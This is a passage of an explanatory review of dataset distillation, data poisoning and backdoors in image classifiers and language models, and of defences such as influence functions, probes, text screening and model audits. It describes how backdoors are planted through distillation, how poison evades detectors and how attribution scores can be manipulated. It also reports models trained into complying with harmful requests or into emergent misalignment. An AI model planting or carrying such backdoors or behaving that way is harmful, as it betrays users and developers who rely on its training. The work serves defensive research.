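Small mismatches at each step can add up over a training run. Cazenavette, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Dataset Distillation by Matching Training Trajectories*, therefore compared longer stretches. They first trained many networks on the real data and recorded how the parameters changed. They then started a new network at a random point on one of these recorded paths, trained it for $N$ steps on synthetic images, and checked how close it came to where the recorded network had been after a larger number of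 steps, $M$:

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{\lVert \hat{\theta}_{t+N} - \theta^*_{t+M} \rVert^2}{\lVert \theta^*_{t} - \theta^*_{t+M} \rVert^2}$$

The loss is 0 if the new network, $\hat{\theta}$, ends exactly where the recorded one, $\theta^*$, did, and 1 if it ends as far from that point as it started. *Technical Report on Text Dataset Distillation* (2025) lists a fourth approach, distribution matching, which makes the synthetic data statistically similar to the real data without following any training steps.

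These are the accuracies on CIFAR-10, where training on all 50,000 images gives 84.8%:

| Training images | 1 per class | 10 per class | 50 per class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random real images | 14.4% | 26.0% | 43.4% |
| Real images nearest the class average | 21.5% | 31.6% | 40.4% |
| Distilled for final performance | not tested | 36.8% | not tested |
| Distilled by gradient matching | 28.3% | 44.9% | 53.9% |
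| Distilled by trajectory matching | 46.3% | 65.3% | 71.6% |

The final-performance figure comes from a different network. Ten images made by trajectory matching, one per class, were slightly better than 500 random real ones, so optimisation cut the number of images needed about fiftyfold. Selecting real images helped much less, and at 50 per class it did worse than random selection. An attribution ranking can also only select existing examples, so these results suggest that it would miss most of the gain possible from designing new ones.

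The gains also shrink as the set grows. Trajectory matching gained 19 points of accuracy when the set grew from one image per class to ten, but only 6 more when it grew to fifty. On the easier MNIST dataset, gradient matching reached 91.7%, 97.4% and 98.8% at the three sizes, while 50 random images per class already gave 97.9%.

Recent work has moved on to ImageNet. *Accelerating Large-Scale Dataset Distillation via Exploration-Exploitation Optimization* (2026) reports 50% accuracy with ten images for each of the 1,000 classes, and 58.9% with fifty. *Condensing Large-Scale Datasets Directly with Minimal Information Loss* (2026) describes distilling ImageNet in 80 minutes, and attributes the remaining gap in accuracy mainly to information that current methods discard. In *Beyond Dataset Distillation* (2026), a synthetic set needed at least 700 images per class, about half the original number,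 to match the full dataset. Some of that set's information was in its soft labels, which are lists of probabilities from a trained network instead of single class names.

### Potency that depends on the network

Distilled images usually work best on the type of network used to make them. When Cazenavette and colleagues tested their ten images per class on three other designs, accuracy fell from 64% to 50%, 46% and 34%. Zhao and colleagues' MNIST images transferred better, with one image per digit giving 92% accuracy on the original design and between 83% and 90% on four others. The large ImageNet set, with 700 images per class, matched the full dataset on three networks of different sizes from the same family. Larger sets may transfer better because they depend less on the quirks of one network, but these studies differ in too many ways to be sure.

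Fine-tuning is a favourable case for distillation because the designer may know the starting parameters exactly. Wang and colleagues took a network already trained on ImageNet and distilled a dataset of 200 bird species into one image per species. Fine-tuning on these images gave 38.8% accuracy, close to the 41.2% from the full bird dataset, while fine-tuning on one random real photo per species gave 7.1%.

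They also adapted networks from one collection of digits to another, using 100 synthetic images. When they knew the network's exact parameters, the distilled images beat random real ones by 3 to 12 points in three tests. When they knew only how the network had been trained, the lead was nearly 6 points in one test but less than 1 point in the other two.

The garden centre's prankster would be in the first position only if they knew which public model the garden centre starts from. If they had to guess, they would be worse off than in either case, because the real model might have a different design.

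### Poison made by distillation

Wang and colleagues also used their method to attack trained classifiers. They designed images that would make a classifier mistake one class for another after a single training step, while still recognising the other classes. They optimised the images on 2,000 trained networks and tested them on others, so the attack didn't require the victim's exact parameters.

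On CIFAR-10, the distilled images were clearly better than mislabelled real images at changing the network's predictions. On MNIST, some of the cruder alternatives did about as well. The attack also required control of the victim's training for one step, using a batch made up entirely of poison and a step size that the attacker had optimised. Someone who only slips a few examples into a dataset controls neither the rest of the batch nor the step size.

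In *Backdoor Attacks Against Dataset Distillation*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) studied a different threat, in which a company that distils data for customers plants a backdoor in the result. They first tried ordinary poisoning by adding a trigger to one of 100 distilled images. The attack success rate was only 15%, while networks without a backdoor gave the attacker's answer 4% to 12% of the time.

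Adding the trigger to some of the original images before distillation gave attack success rates from about 9% to 80%. Liu and colleagues suspect that distillation often discards the trigger as noise. The analogy with poisoning may therefore mislead, because a process that keeps what matters most for the main task may lose a rare behaviour. Optimising the trigger throughout distillation gave success rates above 95% in 14 of 16 combinations of dataset, network and distillation method, and accuracy on clean images hardly changed.

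With gradient matching, even this stronger attack succeeded at most 28% of the time with one image per class, but it usually succeeded with ten. Some backdoors worked on all three network designs tested, while others failed completely on a new one. In some of these failures, the distilled images also couldn't teach the new network to classify clean images.

Liu and colleagues tried nine defences, which inspected the trained model, its inputs or the dataset, and judged none of them effective. One attempt to repair the models left them no better than guessing. These defences were designed for networks trained on ordinary data, and a network trained on 100 synthetic images may be too unusual for them. But a set this small also helps the defender, because a person can look at every image. *InkDrop* (2026) says that small sets are easier to inspect, both manually and automatically, and treats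 this as an obstacle that an attacker has to overcome.

Later work has extended the threat. *Dark Distillation* (Yang, 2025) considers an attacker who intercepts a finished distilled dataset and adds a backdoor without seeing the original data. *SNEAKDOOR* (2026) covers distilled sets made by distribution matching. The survey *The Evolution of Dataset Distillation* (2025) describes an attack on distilled graph data and backdoors that got past several existing defences.

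In these backdoor studies, the attacker supplies or alters the victim's entire training set. The studies show that distilled data from an untrusted source is risky, but they provide little evidence about how few examples an attacker would need to add to someone else's data.

### Five film reviews

Early attempts to distil text produced embeddings instead of words. Embeddings are the lists of numbers that a language model uses to represent tokens, and they differ between models, so the distilled data doesn't transfer to other models. Replacing each embedding with the nearest real word produces a string of unrelated words.

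*Synthetic Text Generation for Training Large Language Models via Gradient Matching* describes GRADMM, a method that produces readable text. GRADMM alternates between adjusting embeddings so that their gradient matches that of real examples and replacing those embeddings with actual tokens. It chooses only tokens to which a language model assigns high probability at that point in the sentence. At the end, it discards texts that no longer fit their label or that match the gradient poorly.

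The method matches gradients only at the model's starting parameters. The researchers justify this with a bound on how far the synthetic and real gradients can drift apart during fine-tuning:

$$\lVert \nabla L_{\text{real}}(\theta_t) - \nabla L_{\text{syn}}(\theta_t) \rVert \le 2 \beta \delta + \varepsilon$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the mismatch at the start, $\delta$ limits how far the parameters move, and $\beta$ limits how sharply the gradients change along the way. Fine-tuning usually moves the parameters much less than pretraining, which keeps the bound small.

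The researchers fine-tuned Phi, a small language model, on three tasks that involve sorting short texts into categories:

| Task | Before fine-tuning | 5 distilled | 5 random real | 100 distilled | 100 random real | 1,000 random real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (SST-2) | 69.6% | 87.0% | 53.6% | 90.0% | 89.7% | 91.2% |
| Emotions in tweets | 43.7% | 84.2% | 56.5% | 86.4% | 83.4% | 96.3% |
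| Film reviews (Rotten Tomatoes) | 65.8% | 82.6% | 73.7% | 85.2% | 84.3% | 88.4% |

On SST-2, five distilled reviews worked as well as fifty random real ones. With 100 examples, the advantage of distilled reviews was only 0.3 points. Training on five random reviews made the model worse than before, so their weak results may partly reflect an unlucky mix of positive and negative reviews. The model could already classify many reviews correctly, so the examples may have clarified the task more than they taught a new skill. All the figures are probably a little too high, because the researchers reported the best test result from several points in each training run.

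The distilled reviews are readable but slightly odd. One complains that the action was "not impressive enough to keep me away from the action center". Requiring likely sentences also improved accuracy, which fell from 90.0% to 80.8% on SST-2 when the researchers converted the embeddings to the nearest words without that requirement.

Distilled text designed on Phi also worked on other models. Fine-tuning Llama-3.2-1B and OPT-1.3B on 20 examples designed on Phi gave accuracies from 78.5% to 89.4%. But the distilled examples beat 20 random real ones by only about 1 percentage point on average, compared with 7 on Phi, partly because random examples worked better on Llama and OPT. With Llama, real examples chosen for variety also beat the distilled ones on one of three tasks and tied on another.

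Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Is Human-Readable Text Necessary for Effective LLM Fine-Tuning?*, trained Llama and Qwen models of 1 to 32 billion parameters directly on embeddings instead of readable text. They optimised 50 to 200 sequences of up to 2,048 tokens each so that training on them would reduce the loss on real text. In one typical comparison, with 50 sequences and the smallest model, accuracy on a general knowledge test was 45.8% before fine-tuning, 45.9% after training on real text and 46.5% after training on the embeddings.

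GRADMM's unreadable text lost information when the program converted embeddings into words, a step that Zhang and colleagues skipped. This difference may explain why their result seems to contradict the finding that readable text worked better. Their data is less useful to an attacker, though, because it is designed for one particular model and can't be used in a dataset or fine-tuning service that accepts only text.

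### Can poison be compressed in the same way?

Distillation shows that designed examples can teach a network far more than the same number of natural ones, at least if the designer knows the network well. This is weak evidence that poison sets could shrink by a similar factor, mainly because networks train on distilled sets alone, while most poison has to take effect when mixed with clean data.

The one-parameter model that learns the mean of 1, 2, 3 and 6 shows the difference. Training on a single 3 gives the same result, so one number can replace all four. If an attacker wants the model to learn 10, a single 10 is enough when the model trains on nothing else. Among 99 clean numbers with a mean of 3, that 10 moves the result only to 3.07. To move it to 10, the attacker would have to plant the number 703, which anyone checking the data would notice. Attacks that lower a classifier's overall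 accuracy have the same problem.

Clean data did much less to weaken the backdoors that Souly and colleagues tested, so a compressed backdoor might keep much of its strength in a large dataset. But a poison set may also have less to compress, because a poisoner may want to teach only one narrow behaviour, whereas a distilled dataset has to teach ten or a thousand classes. Muhamed and colleagues' backdoor in Kimi-K2.5 took only two poisoned examples, which is too few for a fifty-fold reduction.

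The best examples to train on alone may also differ from the best ones to add to other data. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, training on the 50 real images per class that a network most often forgot during training gave 23% accuracy, compared with 43% for random images. Yet Xia, Li and colleagues found that forgettable images made the most effective backdoor poison. Unusual examples are probably more useful when the rest of the data covers the ordinary cases. An attacker who distilled a poison set on its own could therefore end up with examples poorly suited to being mixed with other data.

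Distillation also allows more control over training settings and labels than poisoning usually does. Wang et al. and Cazenavette et al. optimised the step size along with the images, and some ImageNet results rely on soft labels. A poisoner usually has to accept the victim's settings and supply ordinary labels or answers. Clean-label poison also has to look natural, but distilled data doesn't.

More direct evidence comes from experiments that mixed optimised data with clean data. Geiping and colleagues did this with images, and Bouaziz and colleagues with text. Gradient matching worked in both cases, though the optimised text was gibberish. Thrush and colleagues produced more readable text but tested it with almost no clean data. GRADMM's readable reviews are the closest match to the garden centre prankster's case, but the researchers tested them only on simple classification and never mixed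 them with other people's data.

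## Do the same tools help defenders find and remove poison?

Attribution tools have helped developers find and remove training data that caused bad behaviour. But influence functions often miss this data, and in several tests, simpler methods based on the text or the model's activations found more of it.

Defenders have had these tools for as long as attackers have. The survey *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020) points out that Koh and Liang used influence functions both to create adversarial training examples and to correct mislabelled data.

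A defender can screen data before training for examples that would teach an unwanted behaviour, or start from a bad answer after training and look for the training examples that led to it. The two measures of success are recall, the share of the poison that the defender finds, and precision, the share of flagged examples that are poison.

Suppose 100 of the garden centre's 10,000 pairs are poisoned, and a tool flags 90 of them along with 495 (5%) of the clean pairs. Recall is 90%, but precision is only 15%. Deleting everything flagged would remove 6% of the garden centre's data, which would probably do little harm. But 15% precision is a poor basis for accusing whoever supplied the flagged pairs.

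### A bad habit in OLMo 2

*Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026), from Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, examines a behaviour that nobody planted in OLMo 2 7B. The model's developers had published copies from several stages of training. Before preference training, the model refused harmful requests even when they came with a formatting instruction, such as a word limit. After preference training, it often complied with such requests, though it still refused them without the instruction.

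The researchers collected 150 requests on which the two copies differed. For each request, they subtracted the activations on the refusal from those on the harmful answer, then averaged the differences to get a probe. They did the same subtraction for each of the 378,000 preference pairs, using the preferred and rejected answers, and ranked the pairs by how closely the difference pointed in the probe's direction. Then they changed the top 30,000 pairs (8%) and repeated the preference training.

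Deleting those pairs cut the rate of harmful answers by 63%. Swapping the preferred and rejected answers cut it by 78%, with a small drop in maths performance. Swapping probably worked well because many of the top pairs had the harmful answer marked as preferred. The garden centre couldn't swap answers, because its data has only one answer per question.

Two other rankings, a gradient method adapted from LESS and a language model that judged how toxic the answers were, did less well with 30,000 deletions. But both beat the probe at the smallest number of deletions tested, which is closer to the task of finding a few hundred poisoned examples.

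Goodfire estimates that ranking the whole dataset costs about $30 with the probe, $320 with gradients and $500 with the judge. The $30 excludes the cost of building the probe. To find suitable requests, the researchers generated 100 answers to each of 8,000 candidates from each copy of the model, both with and without the formatting instruction. Another language model then scored all 3.2 million answers. A defender who already had examples of the bad behaviour could skip most of this work.

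The largest improvement came from a cruder change, dropping the data from the four worst of the twenty language models that had written the dataset's answers. This cut the harmful behaviour by 84%. Goodfire used the probe to identify those four models, but could drop their data only because the dataset recorded which model had written each answer.

### Screening a million examples before training

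In *Follow the Gradient*, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) screened Tulu 3, a public fine-tuning dataset of 939,343 examples, before using it. They scored each example by how closely its gradient matched the direction of the gradients of known unsafe answers. They then deleted the highest-scoring 20% and called the rest SafeTulu.

To make this affordable, they simplified LoRIF by dropping the curvature and computing gradients only for the last four blocks of layers in a model with 600 million parameters. Processing all 939,343 examples took 61 minutes on eight H100 processors. This would cost about $20 at $2.50 per processor-hour, the rate Goodfire assumed for the H100.

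They then fine-tuned four models on each version of the data and tried to jailbreak them by adding an optimised string of characters to harmful requests. The success rates below therefore measure attacks on the finished model, not poisoning. Each is an average of three training runs:

| Model | All data | Random 20% deleted | 20% deleted by a judge | 20% deleted by He and colleagues' gradient ranking | SafeTulu |
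|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 47.7% | 52.0% | 47.3% | 46.3% | 37.0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 38.0% | 40.0% | 39.0% | 35.3% | 30.3% |
| OLMo-2-1B | 48.3% | 48.0% | 46.3% | 49.0% | 41.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11.7% | 9.7% | 8.7% | 9.3% | 7.0% |

The paper's headline reduction of "up to 22%" is the relative fall for Qwen, whose success rate fell by 10.7 percentage points. The relative fall was larger for Llama-3.1-8B, at 40%, but deleting random examples alone lowered that model's rate by two points. Against a second jailbreak, which leads the model towards a harmful answer over several turns, SafeTulu lowered the success rate by 3 to 7 points. Most scores for general knowledge, maths and coding changed little.

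SafeTulu's lead over the judge, a language model that rated each example's text for safety, depended on how much data the researchers deleted. With 10% deleted, Llama-3.2-1B's rate was 33.7% with the gradient ranking and 35.0% with the judge, a difference well within the margin of error. With 20% deleted, the rates were 30.3% and 39.0%. Reddy and colleagues suggest that the judge had run out of truly damaging examples by then, while the gradient ranking still identified damaging examples that looked harmless.

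Using the gradient ranking to delete 40% of the data worked no better than keeping all of it. One likely reason is that the ranking also removes useful safety examples. Even deleting 20% of the data removed 39% of a subset made to teach models to resist jailbreaks, including some plain refusals.

This approach may fail when the link between the data and the behaviour is less direct. Fine-tuning on insecure code can make a model misbehave on unrelated subjects, an effect called emergent misalignment. Reddy and colleagues compared the gradients of 6,000 insecure code examples and 6,000 secure ones with the gradients of the misaligned answers. In models already trained on the insecure code, a random insecure example scored higher than a random secure one 86.5% of the time for Mistral and 60.4% for Qwen, where guessing would give 50%. Before that training, the figures were 43.1% and 55.2%, so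 a defender who screened the code this way before training would probably have missed the problem.

Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging* describes a method that works before training, at least for some behaviours. It examines preference data through the concepts that a model represents internally, and predicts which of those concepts training will strengthen. As a test, the researchers planted poison that made a model mention goblins in about half its answers, whatever the subject. They found the planted data and removed its effect. They only partly fixed two problems that were already in the data, made-up web links and flattery in reply to nonsensical physics questions. This is weak evidence that the method would catch subtle attacks, because the goblin behaviour is easy to notice and Goodfire sells the software.

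### Planted poison in images

Tracing one bad answer back to a planted set of examples is harder than screening data for general tendencies, and ordinary influence functions have done badly at it. In *Delta-Influence*, Li, Li and colleagues (2024) poisoned image datasets and gave each tool one misclassified test photo to work from.

Their own method measures how influence changes when the defender alters that photo. Suppose a network calls a photo of a parrot a dog. The defender gives the photo a random label, say "ship", blurs or rotates it, and computes every training image's influence score again:

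$$\Delta_j(z) = \text{score}(z, g_j(q)) - \text{score}(z, q)$$

Here $q$ is the parrot photo with the label "dog", and $g_j(q)$ is its altered version. A poisoned image supports the answer "dog" for this parrot but not "ship", so its score drops sharply. The scores of clean images change less consistently. The method repeats this with several alterations and flags images whose score drops under nearly all of them.

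The table shows the share of the poison that each tool found, with its precision in brackets:

| Dataset and attack | TRAK | EK-FAC | Delta-Influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, faint pattern over the whole image | 71% (1.4%) | 100% (2.9%) | 100% (13.3%) |
| CIFAR-10, gradient matching | 50% (1.0%) | 17% (0.8%) | 19% (3.3%) |
| CIFAR-10, small patch in the corner | 94% (1.9%) | 67% (2.8%) | 99% (17.6%) |
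| CIFAR-100, faint pattern over the whole image | 97% (0.5%) | 97% (0.9%) | 100% (2.9%) |
| CIFAR-100, gradient matching | 48% (0.2%) | 47% (0.4%) | 62% (2.1%) |
| CIFAR-100, small patch in the corner | 100% (1.4%) | 70% (3.2%) | 97% (37.3%) |

On CIFAR-10, TRAK flagged about half of all training images, so finding 50% of the gradient-matching poison is no better than guessing. Delta-Influence flagged far fewer images, though most of those were still clean.

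The researchers deleted the flagged images, retrained the model, and counted the defence as a success if the attack then worked less than 5% of the time. Delta-Influence succeeded in all six cases and EK-FAC in three. Accuracy on ordinary photos fell only slightly with Delta-Influence, so its low precision did little damage.

The share of the poison that a defender must find and remove varied widely between attacks. The faint-pattern attack kept working unless nearly all the poison was removed. With gradient matching on CIFAR-10, removing 19% was enough to stop the attack, and when the researchers removed the other 81% instead, the attack still worked every time. About 97 of the 500 poisoned images were therefore enough for the attack to work, and an attacker who had known which ones could have used a fifth of the poison. The defenders found them by examining a network that had already learned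 the poison, with access to the real training data, which an attacker planning ahead doesn't have.

Finding one poisoned image doesn't reliably lead to the others. When the method started from a known poisoned training image instead of a misclassified test photo, it found only 8% of the gradient-matching poison on CIFAR-10, and the attack still worked. Starting from a poisoned image did work as a defence on CIFAR-100. In another experiment, starting from five test photos instead of one raised precision from 49% to 67%.

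### Planted poison in text

Li (2025), in *Detecting Instruction Finetuning Attacks using Influence Function*, applied a similar idea to a small language model that had learned to label text as positive whenever a certain trigger appeared. Li reversed the meaning of the test sentences, for example by negating them, and recomputed the influence scores. An ordinary training example that supported "positive" before the change should oppose it afterwards. A poisoned example depends on the trigger, which is still there, so its influence should stay the same. (Delta-Influence looks for the opposite sign, a collapse in influence, because it changes the label and so breaks the link that the poison created.)

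Li flagged 653 examples using one such reversal, and 23 of them were poison. Combining six kinds of change worked much better on a set of 1,000 examples with 3.3% poison. One way of combining them found all the poison with 66% precision, and a stricter way found 91% of it with no false alarms.

The results were weaker on other models. For TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, the six-part version needed too much memory, and a simpler cut-off found all the poison with 5.9% precision. Since 5% of the data was poisoned, the cut-off flagged about 85% of the dataset, which is hardly better than flagging everything. Even on the small model, scoring 1,000 examples took up to four hours on one processor. For the single-reversal test, Li chose the 100 test sentences richest in the poison's keywords. A real defender wouldn't know those keywords, although Li says the method needs no knowledge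 of the attack.

Removing only some of the poison was sometimes enough here too. In a test with maths problems, Li deleted 100 examples, including only 15 of the roughly 75 poisoned ones in the dataset, and the attack stopped working after retraining.

For some tools, poison becomes harder to find as its share of the data falls. Li, Zhao and colleagues mixed 20 harmful examples into fine-tuning sets of 40, 80 and 250, then checked how often each tool ranked a harmful example as the most influential for a harmful answer. On Llama 2, a plain comparison of gradients did so 95%, 29% and 0.1% of the time. DataInf, a fast version of influence functions, fell from 92.5% to 7.3%. Similarity of activations stayed at about 98%.

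A defender needs to find all 20 harmful examples, not just one, so even that last result is less useful than it sounds. In the set of 250, the 20 examples with the most similar activations included about half of the harmful ones on Llama 2 and only 16% on Mistral.

*f-INE* (2025) describes an influence method that accounts for random differences between training runs. In a dataset poisoned to make a model negative about a politician, the method ranked over 60% of the poisoned examples in the top fifth, compared with 44% for LESS. A defender who deleted that fifth would still leave nearly 40% of the poison in the dataset.

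Combining influence scores with a check of the text gives better results. In *Detect, Unlearn, Restore*, Thota and Nilizadeh (2026) studied models that summarise documents, and poison that made the summaries toxic, biased, factually wrong or opposite in tone to the original. They used influence scores to shortlist training examples, then flagged those whose summaries showed one of these faults. Of the flagged examples, 85% to 92% were poison. They then adjusted the model to undo the effect of those examples without fully retraining it, and recovered 85% of its original behaviour on average.

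Recovery fell only to between 78% and 82% when the attackers knew about the defence and tried to avoid it, for instance by making poison with moderate influence scores. But the tests favoured the defence in other ways. The poison made up at least 2.5% of the data, and often much more, and the text checks looked for the same faults that the researchers had planted.

Thota and Nilizadeh argue that effective poison must have high influence. This may be true of its real influence, but a defender can only estimate this. TRAK's estimates were slightly misleading for one of Muhamed and colleagues' backdoors, so a defender who deleted the highest-scoring examples could have missed the strongest poison.

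### When deleting the top examples changes little

In July 2026, researchers tried to remove several habits from a chat model by deleting the training examples that seemed responsible. The habits included using bold type, telling upset users that their feelings were valid, and presenting both sides of an argument. The researchers fine-tuned a partly trained version of OLMo 3 7B on 25,000 examples of conversation and reasoning. They ranked the examples for each habit in four ways, using EK-FAC, a probe, a comparison of activations, and a language model that read the text. Then they deleted the top 10% or 25% and trained again.

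Deleting the top-ranked examples was generally no better than deleting the same number at random, regardless of the ranking method. The main exception was the tendency to refuse harmful requests, which filtering did change.

Two further tests suggest why. Fine-tuning on only coding problems also produced most of the habits. When the researchers removed bold type from every training answer, the resulting model used bold as often as before. Their best guess is that the model had already learned these habits earlier in training, from data that included similar conversations, and that fine-tuning only switched it into behaving like an assistant. If almost any example can do that, no small group of examples is responsible, so a ranking can't identify one.

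This result is less worrying for someone hunting poison than it first seems, because a planted behaviour usually does depend on particular examples. To check that their tools worked in such a case, the researchers mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 ordinary conversations. The financial advice caused emergent misalignment. They then deleted half the dataset according to each ranking:

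| What they deleted | Share of the bad data deleted | Misaligned answers after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 18.7% |
| Random examples | 50% | 13.9% |
| Top half by EK-FAC | 71% | 12.2% |
| Top half by activations | 68% | 6.1% |
| Top half by a probe | 76% | 2.7% |
| Top half by a model reading the text | 97% | 0% |

The model that read the text did best because the bad data was easy to recognise. All of the bad data was poor financial advice, and the rest of the dataset was general conversation. Poison designed to look innocent would be much harder to recognise. Half of this dataset was also poison, a proportion a defender would rarely face.

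EK-FAC found more of the bad data than chance would, but it left about 1,750 bad examples, enough to preserve most of the effect. Deleting half the bad data at random removed only a quarter of the misaligned answers. With 800 answers per model, the difference of less than two points between EK-FAC and random deletion could also be due to chance.

EK-FAC removed slightly more of the bad data than the activation method did, yet left twice as many misaligned answers, so the share removed doesn't fully explain the results. The examples EK-FAC missed may have been the more harmful ones, or the two training runs may have differed by chance. The probe also had an advantage because the researchers built it by contrasting answers that showed the trait with answers that showed its opposite, which helps cancel out topic and style.

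These results seem to conflict with SafeTulu, where gradients worked better than a model reading the text. The difference is probably because Tulu 3 contained few examples that looked dangerous, so the model soon ran out of them to find.

### Attributions that someone has manipulated

Everything so far assumes that nobody has tampered with the model to change its influence scores. *Influence Attributions can be Systematically Altered by Model Manipulation* (Yadav, Wu and Chaudhuri, 2026) showed that someone who controls a model can alter these scores as they wish by making small changes to the model. An earlier version, *Influence-based Attributions can be Manipulated* (2024), explains that models can behave almost identically and still have different influential examples, so the changes needn't reduce accuracy. The 2024 paper also proves that the scores of some examples can't be manipulated.

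The attack requires control of the model, so the garden centre's prankster, who only adds data, couldn't use it. It matters more when a supplier hands over a finished model with its training data and an attribution report, or when attribution scores decide how much each data owner gets paid. The experiments used only simple classifiers, and nobody has shown the same control over a large language model's scores. The 2024 version proposes that the supplier provide a cryptographic proof that they trained the model as claimed, or that the user check that the model is at a low point of its training loss, as the influence formula assumes.

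### Defences that need no attribution

Some defenders look only at the text. Chen, Zhang and colleagues observed in *Detecting Stealthy Backdoor Samples based on Intra-class Distance for Large Language Models* that poisoned answers tend to share wording, so they form tight clusters when compared by word use, while clean answers are spread out. A defender can remove those clusters before training. This should catch fixed refusals or repeated slogans, but not poison whose answers vary as naturally as clean ones.

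Provenance records show where each example came from, so defenders can drop everything from a suspect source, as Goodfire did with the four language models. If the garden centre knew which crowd worker had written each pair, finding two poisoned pairs from one worker would justify discarding the rest of that worker's pairs. Defenders then don't have to recognise every poisoned example, but this approach fails if the attacker spreads the poison over many accounts.

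Robust training changes the training procedure so that a few examples can't have a large effect. Reddy and colleagues mention an earlier method that discards examples whose gradients are outliers. Ordinary training choices, such as cropping images or adding clean data, can also weaken an attack, but neither is dependable.

The remaining option is to audit the finished model, which requires no training data. *Localize-and-Detect* (Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea, 2026) looks for poison that makes a model insert certain words whenever it does one kind of task, such as writing verse. It compares the fine-tuned model with the base model on 141 tasks and picks the three where their predictions differ most. It then collects both models' answers to those tasks and searches for words that appear in at least 60% of the fine-tuned model's answers and none of the base model's.

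The researchers fine-tuned 108 copies of Llama-3.1-8B, each on 1,000 clean examples plus 10, 30 or 50 poisoned ones. The audit identified the right task for 56 of them. In many of the others, the attack had failed. Among the 53 models where the poison worked at least 60% of the time, the audit identified the right task for 45. It wrongly flagged one of 30 clean models.

The audit depends on having the poisoned task on its list. When Sun and colleagues removed that task, 100 of the 108 models passed as clean. The audit also did worse when the clean data was more varied. With 40 or 100 ordinary tasks in the training data instead of 20, it named the poisoned task for at most two of 12 models, down from eight. Widening the shortlist from three tasks to ten brought the number back to eight, but generating answers took over three times as much compute. Checking all 141 tasks was worse than using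 a shortlist, because 21 of the 30 clean models looked poisoned.

The garden centre's assistant might well pass such an audit. The audit rules out any word the base model mentions even once, and a base model that answers enough questions about balconies will probably recommend sunflowers at some point. For this reason, Sun and colleagues' audit missed two models that had learned to write about birds.

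Thota and Nilizadeh instead audited their summarisation models by making small changes to the input that kept its meaning. Summaries from poisoned models changed two to three times as much as those from clean ones, and the test separated the two groups perfectly. It still caught 95% to 98% of poisoned models when the attackers tried to evade it. It is unclear whether this works with much less poison, or for models that do other tasks.

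### What attackers and defenders each need

A defender has to find most of the poison and can't know in advance how much is enough, whereas an attacker needs only one poison set that works. Suppose the prankster has planted 100 poisoned pairs, and the garden centre deletes the top fifth of its data using a ranking with 60% recall, leaving 40 of them. If the behaviour takes about a hundred pairs to produce, as some backdoors do, the attack has failed. If it takes only two or four, as it did in Muhamed and colleagues' work, the attack may be as strong as before.

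But mistakes can hurt an attacker more than a defender. An attacker with four places to fill can ruin the set with one bad choice, while a defender can wrongly delete thousands of clean examples with little harm, as the SafeTulu and OLMo 2 results show. A mediocre ranking may therefore be more useful to the defender, provided the dataset is large. Deleting a fifth of a fifty-pair dataset would hurt more, but someone at the garden centre can read all fifty pairs instead.

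The defender also sees the real data and the real model, while an outside attacker has to guess from a proxy. A developer with full records of the training run could use metagradients, which are far more accurate than influence functions. None of the defences above tried this, so we don't know how much it would help against planted poison.

The attacker's lasting advantage is knowing which behaviour to look for. Delta-Influence needs at least one wrong answer to start from, and the OLMo 2 probe needed 150 requests that already showed the problem. Defenders have nothing to trace if nobody has triggered the backdoor. Methods that look for unexpected patterns without a starting example, such as Goodfire's prediction of what a dataset will teach, could reduce this advantage, but the only planted behaviour in their tests was constant talk about goblins.

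## What should fine-tuning providers and data publishers restrict?

Companies that fine-tune models for customers gain the most from limiting how many cheap training runs each customer can make. Hiding gradients or attribution scores would probably achieve less, because attackers can compute them on a proxy model or do without them. Most of these limits do little if anyone can download the model.

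Suppose the garden centre fine-tunes its assistant through a hosted service. The prankster can't see the garden centre's account, but they can open their own, test poison sets on the same model, and plant the best one among the pairs that the garden centre collects. The provider can't prevent the planting, because it happens before anyone uploads the data, but it can make the tests slower, more expensive or less informative.

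Sometimes the customer is the attacker, such as someone who wants a model that never refuses requests. Limits on practice runs then matter less, and checks on the uploaded data and the finished model matter more.

The last column of this table covers open-weight models, which anyone can download:

| Restriction | Published attacks that depend on the access | What honest users and defenders would lose | Effect if the model is open-weight |
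|---|---|---|---|
| Withhold gradients and low-level training access | Attribution rankings, gradient matching, influence-guided editing, metagradients | Research on how training changes models, and outside screening of data by gradients | Almost none |
| Withhold detailed losses and intermediate checkpoints | Learned predictors of potency, which train on losses | Early signs of overfitting, and the option of using an earlier version | Almost none |
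| Limit cheap train-and-test runs | Random search, step-by-step search, learned predictors | Comparisons of settings and datasets, and independent safety tests | Little for small models, more for very large ones |
| Ban anonymous accounts | None directly, but extra accounts get round a limit on runs | Privacy, and easy access for students and small firms | Little for practice runs, some where outsiders contribute data |
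| Keep per-example attribution scores private | None of the attacks above used scores that someone else had published | Outside audits, and fair payment of data owners | Little if the training data is public too |
| Withhold attack code and ready-made poison sets | Any attack that takes skill or money to reproduce | Repeatable tests of defences | Some, because open-weight models are the easiest place to run the code |

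### Gradients and low-level training access

A service that returns only a finished model and a few summary figures already prevents any attack that needs that model's gradients, activations or parameters.

Attackers can still compute gradients on a proxy model. In NIST's 2025 taxonomy, Vassilev and colleagues describe transfer from a proxy as the most popular way to make availability poison when the attacker knows only part of the victim's system. Infusion, Rosser and colleagues' method for editing training data, assumes access to a proxy, not the target. NIST also notes that some prompt phrases optimised on open-weight models get past the refusals of closed models.

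How much a provider gains by hiding gradients therefore depends on how well proxies work. The bullseye attack's success rate on images fell from 85% to 8.5% when the attacker used the wrong network, so the restriction would help a lot in that case. In Muhamed and colleagues' tests on language models, a TRAK ranking computed on the target did no better than one computed on another model. Hiding the target's gradients would have barely hindered that attacker, probably because the rankings were inaccurate anyway. The restriction would matter more against metagradients, which are accurate but depend on the details of one training run.

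Withholding gradients from customers would most hurt researchers who study how fine-tuning changes a model. It would hurt outside defenders less because they, like attackers, can use proxy models. Reddy and colleagues, for example, screened Tulu 3 with gradients from a model of only 600 million parameters. The provider could still compute gradients for its own checks. For a closed model, the restriction therefore has few drawbacks, but it offers only weak protection.

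### Losses and checkpoints

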